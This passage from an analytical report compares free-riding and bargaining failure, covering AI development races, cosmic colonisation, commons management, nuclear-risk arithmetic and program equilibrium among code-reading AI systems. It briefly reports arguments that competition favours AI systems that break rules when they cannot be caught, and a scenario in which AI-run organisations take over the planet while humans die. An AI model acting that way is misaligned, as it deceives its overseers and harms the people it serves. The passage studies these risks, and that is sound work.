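Competition may also affect how developers build AI systems. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, make the strongest claim on this side of the dispute. They argue that if humanity ever suffers an existential catastrophe, one from which it cannot recover, the most likely reason will be that rivals did not cooperate to end their AI races. They point to industrial disasters that followed from competitive pressure. Ford designed the Pinto in only 25 months to compete with imported cars, and put the fuel tank where it could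 explode in a rear collision. Boeing rushed out an updated aircraft to keep up with Airbus, and two crashes killed 346 people.

Hendrycks and colleagues also expect competition to select for selfish AI systems. A system that must never break the law has fewer options than one that only has to avoid getting caught. If the second system earns more, its developer will build on it and rivals will imitate it, even if nobody set out to make AI systems dishonest.

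The industrial cases are good evidence that competition erodes safety, but weaker evidence of a commons problem. The people who died were mainly customers, while Ford and Boeing were trying to gain on their rivals. A race between AI developers is a free-riding failure in the full sense only if the disaster would also hurt the developers. The claim about existential catastrophe also covers military races, so it cannot be used to estimate the danger from free-riding alone. In one scenario Hendrycks and colleagues describe, for example, a malfunction sets off a war between automated armies.

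Safety effort resembles a public good. A laboratory that discovers a way to make AI safer can help every developer, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes joint research of this kind as essentially a public good. Similarly, a developer that delays a release for more tests bears the whole cost of the delay, while everyone benefits from the lower risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) concludes that all companies end up investing less in safety than they would like, and none gets further ahead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that many of the harms fall on outsiders, which further weakens the incentive to invest. Some kinds of safety work are profitable, however. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models several firms that build competing products on one supplier's language model. Competition generally leads these firms to invest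 more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, but the supplier may invest too little because it does not receive the full value of its improvements.

An experiment with people supports the idea that competitors in a race knowingly cut corners on safety. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and risk preferences alone did not explain the pattern. The setting was far simpler than a real company. Governments may face a similar temptation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI rather than lag behind a rival.

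According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), such a race is a tragedy for the racers only if catastrophe is likely and severe enough to outweigh even the gains of a winner who takes everything, and if the racers take this into account. The second condition is more doubtful. If it fails, the racers still waste money on duplicated research and on bidding for the same staff, but that loss is much smaller.

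If both conditions hold, the racers may hold back because of the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms advance towards a safety threshold and share the risk of disaster. They race forever when the risk is low and do not race when it is high, although hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a slower pace. The public goods formula gives a similar result for small groups. With two players, each gains by contributing when the multiplier exceeds two. A race between two well-informed developers is therefore the easiest to stop, and the free-riding argument is stronger where there are many developers or where most of the damage falls on other people.

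### A frontier without owners

Outer space may be the largest commons. Hanson (1998) built the model in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* to explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations, but it applies to any colonists who spread from star to star. They settle at a star, build up resources, and launch "seeds" that found new colonies. Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed stars, so whoever arrives first gets them. He also assumes that colonies differ in what they value and act independently, and that colonisation continues for a very long time.

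Suppose that each colony at the frontier can launch enough seeds for two, on average, to survive and found new colonies. One colony could give up some of this growth for speed. It would lose more seeds on the way but would still more than replace itself, and its descendants would reach new stars first and become the frontier. Others could overtake them in the same way, until colonists were moving at the highest speed they could sustain and, on average, just one seed from each colony survived. By then, colonists at the frontier would mainly value whatever kept them there.

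Hanson compares colonisation to a wildfire that burns through the cosmic commons and leaves charcoal and ash. Colonists use up resources that might have supported lasting civilisations in order to reach the next star sooner. As with the lake, but on a far larger scale, whatever one colonist leaves unused goes to another, so the commons can be depleted without any colony attacking another.

A rule against such haste would be hard to enforce. In a mailing-list message of March 1998, Hanson explained that enforcers would have to catch colonists who were already moving faster than the rest, and that the resources needed to catch them would grow roughly exponentially with the size of their lead.

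Hanson admits that he did not consider property rights or other forms of coordination between colonies in much detail. Frontier colonists would also leave behind many resources that could support only slow growth, and slower settlers might use them later. *Space races* points out that the result depends on short journeys and many generations, which give selection time to work. Colonists who travelled very long distances in a few generations might behave differently. Hanson (2008) argues that how people's descendants treat the frontier depends on how strongly they coordinate at a crucial stage, so depletion isn't inevitable even on his account.

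### Commons that people have kept

People have often managed to coordinate. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described mountain pastures in Switzerland, village forests in Japan and irrigation systems in Spain that users had maintained for centuries without dividing them into private plots or leaving the government to run them. Her work is the main reason to doubt that selfish users must ruin a shared resource.

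Her successful cases had several things in common. It was clear who could use the resource. The rules suited local conditions, and most people bound by them could help change them. Users, or monitors who answered to them, watched how much everyone took. Penalties started small and rose with repeated offences, and there were cheap ways to settle disputes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* identifies monitoring, enforceable quotas and graduated sanctions as conditions that can sustain a commons, but it is far from certain that AI agents would meet them.

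Monitoring could be the easiest condition to meet, because software can record every withdrawal from a shared account and an AI monitor can run continuously. But the record is of little use unless it shows who made each withdrawal. That is harder to establish for AI agents than for villagers, because one person can run fifty agents under different names, just as the diner in Hammond and colleagues' example could hold fifty tables.

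Quotas need someone with the power to enforce them. A company that runs all the agents can cap what each may take, as a sole owner of the lake would. Agents that belong to different companies may have no common authority. In that case, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, agents that respect a shared resource quickly lose out to those that do not.

Sanctions have their own free-riding problem. In the game that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues use, players can join a group whose members may spend one token to take three from another member. Someone who contributes nothing instead of 20 tokens gains about 15. If each of the other six spends one token on punishment, the free-rider loses 18 and would have done better to contribute. But each of the six would rather keep the token and let the others punish. Some language models joined such groups readily in these tests, while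 others mostly stayed out. Hammond and colleagues list methods by which agents learn to reward or penalise each other, but as of 2025 nobody had made them work with language-model agents or in real-world settings.

Graduated sanctions also take time, because they depend on someone overfishing a little, paying a small fine and learning from it. In the simulated lake, the fishers see each other's catches only after everyone has fished, so a single month of overfishing can destroy the stock before anyone is fined. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) warns that AI agents could recreate the problems Ostrom found in unmanaged commons at a scale and speed that strain existing institutions. Slowing the agents down, for example by capping hourly withdrawals, would give institutions time to respond, but someone with authority over all the agents would have to impose the cap.

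Ostrom's herders and farmers also depended on the resources they protected. If the pasture failed, their own animals went hungry, so they had a reason to attend meetings and pay for guards. The companies in the production web don't need drinking water or oxygen. Their AI systems would have a reason to protect the water and oxygen only if those systems still acted for people who needed them.

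## How much each kind of failure can cost

People may judge which of two outcomes is worse by how far the parties fall below the no-interaction baseline, by whether they can ever recover the loss, or by the expected loss, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. A small loss every year can add up to more than a disaster that almost never happens. War looks worse than free-riding on the first measure, but the comparison is less clear on the other two.

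### How far the parties can fall

If nobody contributes to a public good, as in the seven-player game described earlier, each party keeps what it had. A single player can do worse, since someone who puts in all 20 tokens while the others give nothing gets back only about 4.6. But the pool multiplies whatever goes in, so the other six together gain more than that player loses, and the group can't end up with less than the 140 tokens it began with. When a public good is undersupplied, the most the group can lose is the gains from cooperating.

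The gains lost when a public good is undersupplied can be enormous. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth, no country can afford to deflect it alone, and each waits for the others to pay. Everyone dies, yet nobody falls below the no-interaction baseline, because the asteroid would have hit anyway. The baseline separates harms the parties inflict on each other from harms they fail to prevent, but both kinds can kill everyone.

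In a war, the parties can also lose what they had before they met, and their losses are limited only by their power to destroy. Clifton warns that losses from failed bargaining may grow massively with the actors' capabilities. A war can at most destroy everything that exists, but an extorter who carries out a threat can do worse by creating something terrible, such as suffering on a vast scale.

A commons that can collapse falls between these cases, and where it falls depends on what its users had before. In the simulated lake, five fishers take all 100 tons of fish in the first month, 20 tons each. A fisher who would otherwise have had no fish is 20 tons better off. One who bought a boat worth 50 tons of fish, expecting to use it all year, is 30 tons worse off. A village that used to have the lake to itself could have taken 600 tons over the year, so the arrival of four newcomers leaves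 it 580 tons worse off. Users cannot lose more than the value of the resource to them plus whatever they built around it, but if the resource is air or drinking water, they can lose everything.

### Whether the loss can be undone

If nobody builds a flood wall this year, someone can build it next year, and the loss is whatever floods destroy in the meantime. Other failures cannot be made up later, as with the asteroid or with deaths for lack of a vaccine. A failure to produce something can also become permanent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, counts a complete end to technological development as an existential catastrophe, even though it would destroy nothing that people already have.

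A tiny difference in the use of a commons can decide whether the damage is permanent. If the fishers leave 5 tons in the lake, the stock doubles to 10 by the next month, and four months without fishing can then bring it back to 100. If they leave 4 tons, the fish never return. Users may not know where the threshold lies. Bostrom imagines a world in which greenhouse gases build up for a long time with little visible effect, and then temperatures shoot up. People who learned of the danger only at that point could not escape it by emitting slightly less.

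A large war may do lasting damage, even though countries can rebuild their cities afterwards. In describing a survey about large-scale nuclear war, defined as one that causes at least 10 million deaths, the Belfer Center at Harvard says that such a war could have irreversible global consequences. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a war between automated defence systems to the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacted to each other and wiped a trillion dollars off share prices within minutes. The market soon recovered, but deaths in a war that started the same way could not be reversed.

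Bostrom defines the "devastation" of civilisation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts for over a decade. Humanity might recover from either. He chose a threshold short of extinction because losses this large would already justify drastic changes in how the world governs itself.

### Does a worse crash make people more careful?

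The expected loss depends on how often the parties fail, and they may take fewer chances when failure would be worse. Chicken makes it possible to calculate how much this matters. In Clifton's table, each driver loses 10 in a crash. The calculation below extends his table by replacing the 10 with *K*, where *K* is greater than 1, and does not come from his agenda.

Suppose that the other driver dares with probability *q*. A driver who dares gets 1 if the other swerves and −*K* if the other dares, which is worth (1 − *q*) − *Kq* on average. A driver who swerves gets 0 or −1, which is worth −*q*. A driver has no reason to prefer either choice when the two are equal:

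(1 − *q*) − *Kq* = −*q*

This gives *q* = 1/*K*. In the equilibrium in which both drivers choose at random, each dares with probability 1/*K*, so they crash with probability 1/*K*². Each driver loses *K* in a crash, so each one's expected loss from crashes is *K* × 1/*K*² = 1/*K*. Gains and losses of face cancel out on average, so this is the driver's whole expected loss.

In the game of chicken, the average loss is smaller when a crash would be worse, because players drive straight less often. *Emergence of Cooperation in the thermodynamic limit* (2018) gives the probability of driving straight as *r*/*s*, where *r* is the reputation at stake and *s* is the loss from injury. In its model of very large populations, players also fight less as the loss from injury grows.

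Now suppose that the drivers do not adjust, and each goes on daring 10% of the time whatever a crash costs.

| Cost of a crash, *K* | How often each driver dares in equilibrium | How often they crash in equilibrium | Expected loss in equilibrium | Expected loss if each dares 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 |
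| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 10 |

If a crash means a loss of 1,000, drivers who dare 10% of the time lose an average of 10 a play, which is 10,000 times the equilibrium loss. They could avoid losing this much with less caution than the equilibrium requires. If both dare equally often, the expected loss is *K*, the loss from a crash, times the square of that frequency. When a crash becomes 100 times worse, drivers can therefore keep the expected loss the same by daring a tenth as often. A greater danger raises the expected loss only if people reduce their risk-taking by less than this.

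A driver who dares when *K* is 1,000 can expect to gain only if the other dares less than once in a thousand times. If the other dares one time in ten, the driver has underestimated the danger at least a hundredfold. In Chicken, then, the case for alarm depends on the drivers having mistaken beliefs. Incompatible commitments fit this account, since each party commits itself expecting the other to give way. Private information can lead to war without such a mistake, as in the example of North and South, but a rational party will risk a ruinous war only if it thinks the war very unlikely. Its average loss from taking that risk is then smaller than the gain it hopes for.

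### How mistaken people might be

President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even", according to Hendrycks and colleagues. For drivers in equilibrium to crash one time in three, *K* would have to be about 1.7, which would make nuclear war less than twice as bad as backing down. It is hard to believe that either leader thought so. One reported remark is not enough to tell whether Kennedy's figure was far too high or the two governments were running risks that no sensible estimate of the stakes could justify.

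Forecasters give lower odds over a longer period. In the survey that the Belfer Center describes, the median expert put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe with at least 10 million deaths by 2045 at 5%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave a median of 1%. Multiplying these figures by 10 million gives an expected loss of at least 500,000 lives using the experts' estimate and 100,000 using the superforecasters'. The expected loss could be much larger, because a nuclear war might kill far more than 10 million people.

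*Cooperation in Intergroup, N-Person and Two-Person Games of Chicken* compares a game between two teams of two with games between two individuals and among four. Players could signal their intentions before every round. Those in teams were considerably less cooperative, although the coordination problem was of similar size. Governments and companies also decide in groups, so results from single players may overstate their caution. However, laboratory players risk nothing comparable to a war.

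AI could make mistakes about the danger more common. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a weaker state can gain ground quickly if it is better at adopting a new kind of weapon. Its rivals may not know how far the balance of power has shifted, and one of them may go to war wrongly believing that it will gain.

Some mistakes have nothing to do with the other side's strategy. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that an AI system in his place could have started a nuclear war. Where both sides retaliate automatically, one error is enough to start a war. If each side had a false alarm in one encounter out of 10,000, there would be a war in about one encounter out of 5,000. If a crash is a loss of 1,000, the expected loss would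 be 0.2, which is 200 times the expected loss in the equilibrium of Chicken. Since the rate of false alarms does not fall as weapons become more destructive, the expected loss rises in proportion to the damage.

### A few dangerous actors or a great many careless ones

Bostrom describes two ways in which ordinary incentives could devastate civilisation. In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors can cause the devastation and have an incentive to do so. In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage, and the damage adds up to devastation. Both depend on what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition, a world like the present one, in which states cannot reliably prevent crimes, no authority can reliably solve global coordination problems, and many people act largely out of self-interest.

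Bostrom's main example of Type-2a is a nuclear first strike that the attacker would survive. During the Cold War each superpower could hide missiles in submarines, so neither could disarm the other in one strike. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches were hard to detect. Whoever struck first would then suffer fairly little damage, and the victim would lose everything.

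More destructive weapons encourage caution in Chicken, but here they can have the opposite effect. To illustrate with numbers that are not Bostrom's, suppose an attacker loses 1 and its victim loses 1,000. If both states decide to attack, each has an even chance of striking first. A state that waits loses 1,000 if its rival attacks and nothing otherwise. A state that decides to attack loses about 500 on average if its rival does the same, and 1 if its rival waits. Attacking is therefore the better choice if a state thinks its rival is more than 0.2% likely to attack. If the victim lost only 10, that likelihood would have to exceed 18%.

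Two states that fully trusted each other would both wait, and neither would lose anything. But when the weapons are destructive enough, even a slight suspicion will make a state attack, and its rival has reason to fear this. If each expects the other to strike, both will strike, so both are right. This danger differs from the one in Chicken, where a driver who knows the other won't swerve prefers to swerve.

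Type-2b can also be devastating because the people who cause the damage barely feel their own share of it. Bostrom's example is a much worse version of global warming, in which temperatures rise by 15 or 20°C, compared with actual forecasts of around 3 to 4.5°C by 2100 without significant action. He then considers an action that saves a person some fraction of their annual income but devastates civilisation if half the world's population takes it. He thinks a saving of less than 1% might be enough to tempt that many people.

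A rough calculation, again not his, shows why the size of the disaster would not deter people. Suppose that the damage grows in proportion to the number of people who take the action, and that when half the world does (about 4 billion people), everybody loses the equivalent of 100 years' income. One person's action adds a four-billionth of that damage, which costs that person less than a second's income, while a saving of 1% is worth more than three days' income. Even if the disaster were ten times worse, the action would still be worth taking for anyone who considered only their own costs. In the corresponding game of Chicken, by contrast, a driver who dares bears a full share of the damage from a crash.

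Changing people's attitudes would help more with Type-2a than with Type-2b. Bostrom notes that a safe first strike would be far less alarming between states that felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do, and only a handful of governments would have to change. With Type-2b, if people became twice as altruistic, so that it took a saving of 2% rather than 1% to tempt half the world, disaster would be averted only when the saving fell between those two figures. A single actor becoming more cautious may not help much against a Type-2a vulnerability and does practically nothing against Type-2b.

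Bostrom's types do not correspond exactly to bargaining failure and free-riding. He also counts as Type-2a a hypothetical history in which physicists calculated a 1% chance that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere, and needed ten more years to be sure. They might have gone ahead with the test for fear that Germany would build a bomb first. A race between a few AI developers would resemble this case because each could impose a risk on everybody, even though the race is a free-riding failure if each would gain by breaking an agreement to slow down.

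### People outside the game

The expected loss in Chicken covers only the two drivers. Suppose bystanders also lose 1,000 in a crash. If each driver loses 100, the drivers crash once in 10,000 meetings, and bystanders lose 0.1 per meeting on average. If safer cars cut each driver's loss to 10, the drivers crash once in 100 meetings, and bystanders lose 10 per meeting on average. Each driver still judges the other correctly, so when others bear most of the harm, the case for alarm no longer depends on mistaken beliefs.

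Hendrycks and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons could make it easier for leaders to go to war, because leaders who could attack without risking their own soldiers would face less opposition at home. The people under attack would still be at risk. Hendrycks and colleagues also imagine leaders who expect a 99% chance of losing a war unless they automate their weapons, and a 10% chance of human extinction if they do. Leaders who regard defeat as no better than extinction may choose automation. For a neutral country, which has no defeat to avoid, that choice only adds a 10% chance of extinction.

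Outsiders can suffer even without a war. Bostrom recounts that American scientists expected the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT, but it released 15 million. The fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

Small wars can also grow to involve countries that had no part in the original dispute. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) treats the chance that this leads to a war between great powers as the product of four factors: how often smaller wars break out, how often great powers join on opposite sides, how often the fighting then escalates, and how often attempts to calm it fail. There were 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. Kempkey and colleagues expect AI to increase the pressure to escalate, but they judge only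 the direction of the change and do not estimate the risk of a great-power war. Their argument still weakens the common assumption that researchers of catastrophic risk can set smaller wars aside, because counting only the deaths in each small war leaves out its contribution to the chance of a much larger one.

Free-riding also harms outsiders. Many of the people who will inherit an empty lake or a hotter planet have not been born, so they cannot take part in any agreement about it. Outsiders sometimes benefit when cooperation breaks down. Airlines that agree to keep fares high face a social dilemma, since each can gain by undercutting the rest, and passengers are better off when one does. Even a successful bargain may not protect outsiders. In Critch's story, three AI-run organisations divide the planet without a fight while the people living on it die.

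### When a lost future counts as a loss

Whether a forgone gain can be as bad as a war depends partly on whether it matters that people who could have existed never do. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates what humanity would lose if it never settled other stars. He assumes about 10¹³ stars in the local supercluster of galaxies and about 10¹⁰ people living around each, which gives a population of 10²³. Humanity would lose over ten trillion potential lives for each second it delayed settling them, or about 10²⁹ if computers can run simulated human minds.

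Someone who wants to maximise total well-being would regard these missing lives as a loss if they would have been worth living. On that view, the death of everyone alive today would be terrible mainly because nobody would come after them. The present population of about 8 billion is less than a ten-trillionth of the population Bostrom describes. A failure to cooperate that left everyone alive but permanently prevented such a future would then be almost as bad as a war that killed everyone. Hanson's colonists could cause this kind of loss.

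A delay matters much less than a permanent loss. Bostrom calculates that reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, because galaxies last for billions of years. On this view, an undersupplied public good is a comparable catastrophe only if it causes a permanent loss or makes one more likely.

Other people think that morality concerns only those who exist or will exist, so nobody is wronged by never being born. For them, a war that killed everyone would be far worse than a failure to settle the stars. Bostrom estimates that if no one alive now could expect to benefit from space settlement, sudden extinction would take an average of about 40 years of life from each person. That would be a very large disaster, but he puts it in the same broad range as poverty, hunger and disease. If there were even a small chance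 that some people alive today could live long enough to benefit from space settlement, they might also lose an enormous amount if it never happened, and the gap between extinction and a failure to settle space would narrow.

Executed threats are the worst failure for anyone who thinks preventing suffering matters more than anything else. On a strict version of this view, a future that never happens is no loss, because an empty universe contains no suffering. Even a tiny chance that an extorter would create suffering on a cosmic scale could then outweigh every forgone gain.

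The total view gives a less one-sided answer. Suppose an extorter carried out a threat and created suffering equal in scale and intensity to the happiness of a good future. Extinction would lose that happiness, while the executed threat would lose it and add an equal amount of suffering. Relative to the good future, the executed threat would be twice as bad as extinction, so it would contribute more to the expected loss only if it were more than half as likely as extinction.

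## Which failure remains when AI systems can make binding commitments

Many of the disasters described so far happen because the parties cannot rely on each other's promises. AI systems may be able to make more binding commitments than governments or companies can, for example by letting others read their code. If this ability prevented free-riding but not bargaining failure, there would be a strong reason to prepare for wars and executed threats rather than ruined commons.

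### Agreeing on terms and enforcing them

Political scientists used to sort international problems into those that resembled the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the difficulty is cheating, and those where states had to settle on one of several arrangements. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that nearly every problem involves both difficulties. There are many ways to write an arms or trade treaty, and states disagree about which is best, so they have to bargain over the terms before they can enforce them.

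In his model, two states choose between two deals, one favouring each state. As long as neither gives in, both are worse off for having no deal. The first to give in accepts the deal that favours the other, and the states then play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each is tempted to cheat.

Suppose the favoured state gets 1 a year and the other gets 0, while without a deal each loses 5 a year. A state that cheats gets 2 a year until the other notices, after which neither cooperates again. If the states discount the future by 10% a year, even the one with the worse deal gains by cheating only if it can hide it for more than 12.5 years. At a discount rate of 1%, it would have to hide the cheating for more than 125 years, so agreements are easier to enforce when states are more patient.

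Patience has the opposite effect on bargaining, because it makes both states hold out longer. A state that cares about distant years values the better deal more and minds a year's delay less. With these payoffs and a discount rate of 10%, Fearon finds that in the least efficient equilibrium the states settle within a year about 63% of the time, with an average delay of one year. At a rate of 1%, his formula gives an average delay of ten years and only about a 10% chance of settling in the first year.

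A longer delay is not necessarily worse for the states themselves. In this equilibrium, holding out is on average worth no more than giving in at once, so the stand-off uses up the whole advantage the states were competing for. This is true at either discount rate, and patient states lose the same share of the future's value in ten years as impatient ones do in one. But a longer delay is much worse for people who suffer throughout it and have no say, such as civilians in a civil war.

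The result also depends on states having only two deals to choose from. If they can offer any split and know how much each loses by waiting, standard models predict that they will agree at once. If they don't know each other's losses, Fearon reports that the theory gives no clear answer. Some models predict immediate agreement when states lose little by waiting, and others predict very long delays because a state that loses little holds out to show this.

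### What happened when monitoring improved

Arms control gives some idea of what happens when enforcement suddenly becomes easier. In the 1950s the Soviet Union refused to let inspectors in because it expected them to spy. Nikita Khrushchev told an American diplomat that stopping them would be like trying to stop a mouse from going for the cheese. American governments argued that they could not safely sign agreements they could not verify. Fearon describes the decade's negotiations as not serious, especially on the American side.

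In the early 1960s, satellites made it possible to observe missile deployments from space. Better monitoring removed one obstacle to an agreement, and the United States and the Soviet Union could then bargain in earnest over the SALT I agreements of 1972. The main obstacles became which missiles to count and who would back down over their number.

Fearon thinks the second difficulty was there all along. In 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up the resulting bargaining power without getting enough in return. He was willing to pay for an arms race to get better terms later.

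Trade negotiations show a similar pattern. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, governments made the decisive concessions only when the American negotiators' authority from Congress was about to expire. The governments had good reason to hold out for better terms because they expected the agreement to last.

These cases do not show that bargaining is generally the greater obstacle. States have little reason to negotiate seriously over a deal that nobody could enforce, so people who study negotiations will mostly see disputes over terms and miss the deals that fear of cheating prevented.

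### Two phases, but not two catastrophes

Treating free-riding and bargaining failure as two phases of one problem fits arms control well. But the phases do not correspond to mutual destruction and undersupplied public goods, because failed talks may leave everyone where they were and a broken promise can start a war, as with Fearon's gunslingers.

The damage depends more on what the parties can do to each other while they have no deal. Fearon distinguishes bargaining over new benefits from attempts to renegotiate an existing arrangement, as when a government threatens a trade war unless others open their markets further. If bargaining over new benefits fails, the parties forgo a gain, but if a renegotiation fails and one side carries out its threat, they lose something they already had.

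His model also has only two states, so cooperation requires both. When many parties could share a benefit, one of them can skip both phases and still enjoy what the others produce. Whether binding commitments prevent free-riding therefore depends largely on the number of parties.

### Programs that read each other

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004. Instead of choosing an action, each player submits a computer program to act for it, and each program can read the other's code before acting. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

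Take the Prisoner's Dilemma from the start of the report, where two cooperators get −1 each, two defectors get −2 each, and a lone defector gets 0 to the cooperator's −3. One possible program is:

*If the other program's code is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

If both players submit this program, both cooperate and each gets −1. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets −2 at best. Neither gains by switching, so cooperation is an equilibrium even though the players meet only once and no court enforces their agreement.

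The program is fragile, because a stray comma in the other's code would make it defect. Researchers have studied a more flexible program, FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that two FairBots will both find the proof and cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's.

Kalai and colleagues proved a more general result in 2010, the commitment folk theorem. Clifton draws on it to argue that agents can reach any efficient outcome in equilibrium if each does better than it could guarantee for itself. The agents must be able to make commitments that depend on each other's commitments and to use a shared source of chance, such as a coin flip that both can see. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation qualifies because it gives each player more than the −2 it can guarantee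 itself by defecting.

Other agreements qualify too. Suppose the programs use a shared random number so that both cooperate 60% of the time, and player 1 defects while player 2 cooperates the other 40%. Player 1 then gets −0.6 on average and player 2 gets −1.8. If player 1 submits a program that accepts only this lottery and otherwise defects, player 2 does better by accepting it, since mutual defection gives −2. But player 2 could submit a program that accepts only the reverse lottery. If each player submits the program that favors itself, both programs defect.

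Commitment removes the temptation to cheat, but the players now have a bargaining problem. Each prefers a different agreement, and they can fail to agree on any. There is also an equilibrium in which both programs always defect, since a player gains nothing by cooperating with such a program.

Clifton mentions another reason a player might submit DefectBot, a program that always defects. If players could also punish each other, a player might fear an opponent who punishes FairBot but not DefectBot. He considers this possible but implausible.

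This assumes that each player can understand the other's program and be sure that this program is the one that will act. That is easy with two lines of code but much harder with a large neural network, because nobody can yet prove from its code how it will behave. Two such systems might still hand a particular decision to a short program that both could check.

### Demands made before the other side's are known

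A program that reads another program's code can still contain a demand that its owner chose beforehand. Suppose two AI systems must divide a territory worth 100. Each can be firm and insist on 70, or flexible and accept any share of at least 30 that the other's demand leaves. Two flexible systems split the territory equally, and two firm ones go to war and lose 100 each.

| This side's payoff, then the other's | Other side is flexible | Other side is firm |
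|---|---|---|
| **This side is flexible** | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| **This side is firm** | 70, 30 | −100, −100 |

If a system thinks there is a 10% chance that the other is firm, being firm is worth 53 on average and being flexible is worth 48. If both think so, both are firm and they go to war. Being firm is worth more unless the chance that the other is firm exceeds about 13%.

Transparency does not solve this problem, because a system has more reason to make a firm demand if the other can see it and give way, as when a driver in a game of chicken visibly throws away the steering wheel. The owners could inspect each other's plans before submitting their programs, but then each would have a reason to commit before the inspection.

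Clifton adds that being modestly better able to make commitments might make things worse, since actors who could make more credible threats might make them more often. He also suggests that agents could partly remedy this by committing in advance to a second bargaining procedure if their first demands clash, and to a third if the second fails. That helps if they are less stubborn about procedures than about shares, but they could clash at every level.

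As in Chicken, the war in this example requires a mistake, and binding promises don't correct it. They do remove the fear of being cheated, so for two parties there is a strong case for worrying more about bargaining failure.

### Gaining by staying out

The case is weaker when there are many parties. The Coase theorem holds that people who can bargain freely and enforce their agreements at no cost will reach an efficient outcome. In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (1997, published in a journal in 2000), Dixit and Olson point out that when bargaining is voluntary, each party first decides on its own whether to take part, and only those who do then bargain.

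As an example with invented numbers, suppose ten countries could build an epidemic warning system that costs 100 and is worth 30 to each of them. Their AI systems negotiate for them, can make any agreement binding, and split the cost equally among the countries that join. If all ten join, each pays 10 for a net gain of 20. But a country that stays out gains 30, because the other nine will still build the system and cannot exclude it.

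The same is true when five to nine countries have joined. When only four remain, each pays 25 and gains 5. If one of them left, the other three would value the system at only 90 and would not build it, so all four stay. This equilibrium, in which four countries pay, is efficient, since the countries gain 200 between them, but each would rather be one of the six that pay nothing.

The example does not determine which four countries will join. There is also an equilibrium in which nobody joins, since a country that joined alone could not afford the system. In the equilibrium where all ten decide independently and are equally likely to join, each joins with a probability of about 13%, and four or more join only about 3% of the time. With twenty countries, the chance of success falls below 2%. Healy (2007), in *Equilibrium Participation in Public Good Economies*, notes that in Dixit and Olson's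 model too, the chance of an efficient outcome falls as the number of players grows.

Dixit and Olson find outcomes that range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small transaction costs upset the efficient one. In the example, each of the four gains only 5, so none would take part in the negotiations if doing so cost 6. If the warning system were worth 25.10 to each country, the four would gain only 0.10 each, and a cost of 0.11 would stop them. Dixit and Olson conclude that restoring efficiency requires a kind of coercion.

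Later work supports the distinction between two parties and many. In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Paltseva and Ellingsen find that two players in their model of contract negotiations always reach an efficient outcome, even if taking part is voluntary. With more than two players, every equilibrium they consider is inefficient in some situations. Being able to exclude outsiders does not necessarily help. In *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva 2011), some parties profit by letting others build a shared facility and then negotiating for access.

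When Hong and Lim (2016) had people play Dixit and Olson's game, the players fell short of full efficiency, but by somewhat less than the theory predicts, particularly in larger groups. This suggests that the 3% figure is too pessimistic, at least for people, but a laboratory game cannot show how AI systems would behave.

AI systems might also be able to use the commitments that let the two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate. Each country could submit a program that pays 10 if all ten countries pay and nothing otherwise. A country that dropped out would then lose its gain of 20, so none would drop out. The countries in Dixit and Olson's game cannot do this, because those that join will bargain efficiently among themselves even if some countries stay out.

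But binding promises not to pay are as easy to make as binding promises to pay. Suppose one country commits to staying out before the others commit to anything. The other nine would rather pay about 11 each than go without the warning system, so the first country gets its 30 without paying. Every country would like to be in that position, but if seven bind themselves to staying out, each expecting the others to go ahead, the remaining three cannot afford the system and nobody gets one.

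These commitments are incompatible, like those of the two firm systems, but each party made its commitment in order to leave the cost to others. Binding promises therefore move free-riding among many parties to the time before anyone signs, when it is hard to distinguish from hard bargaining. The two failures still do different damage, since the countries end up without a warning system rather than at war. That difference would be much less reassuring if they had failed to agree on how to keep the air breathable.

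### Making disagreement less costly

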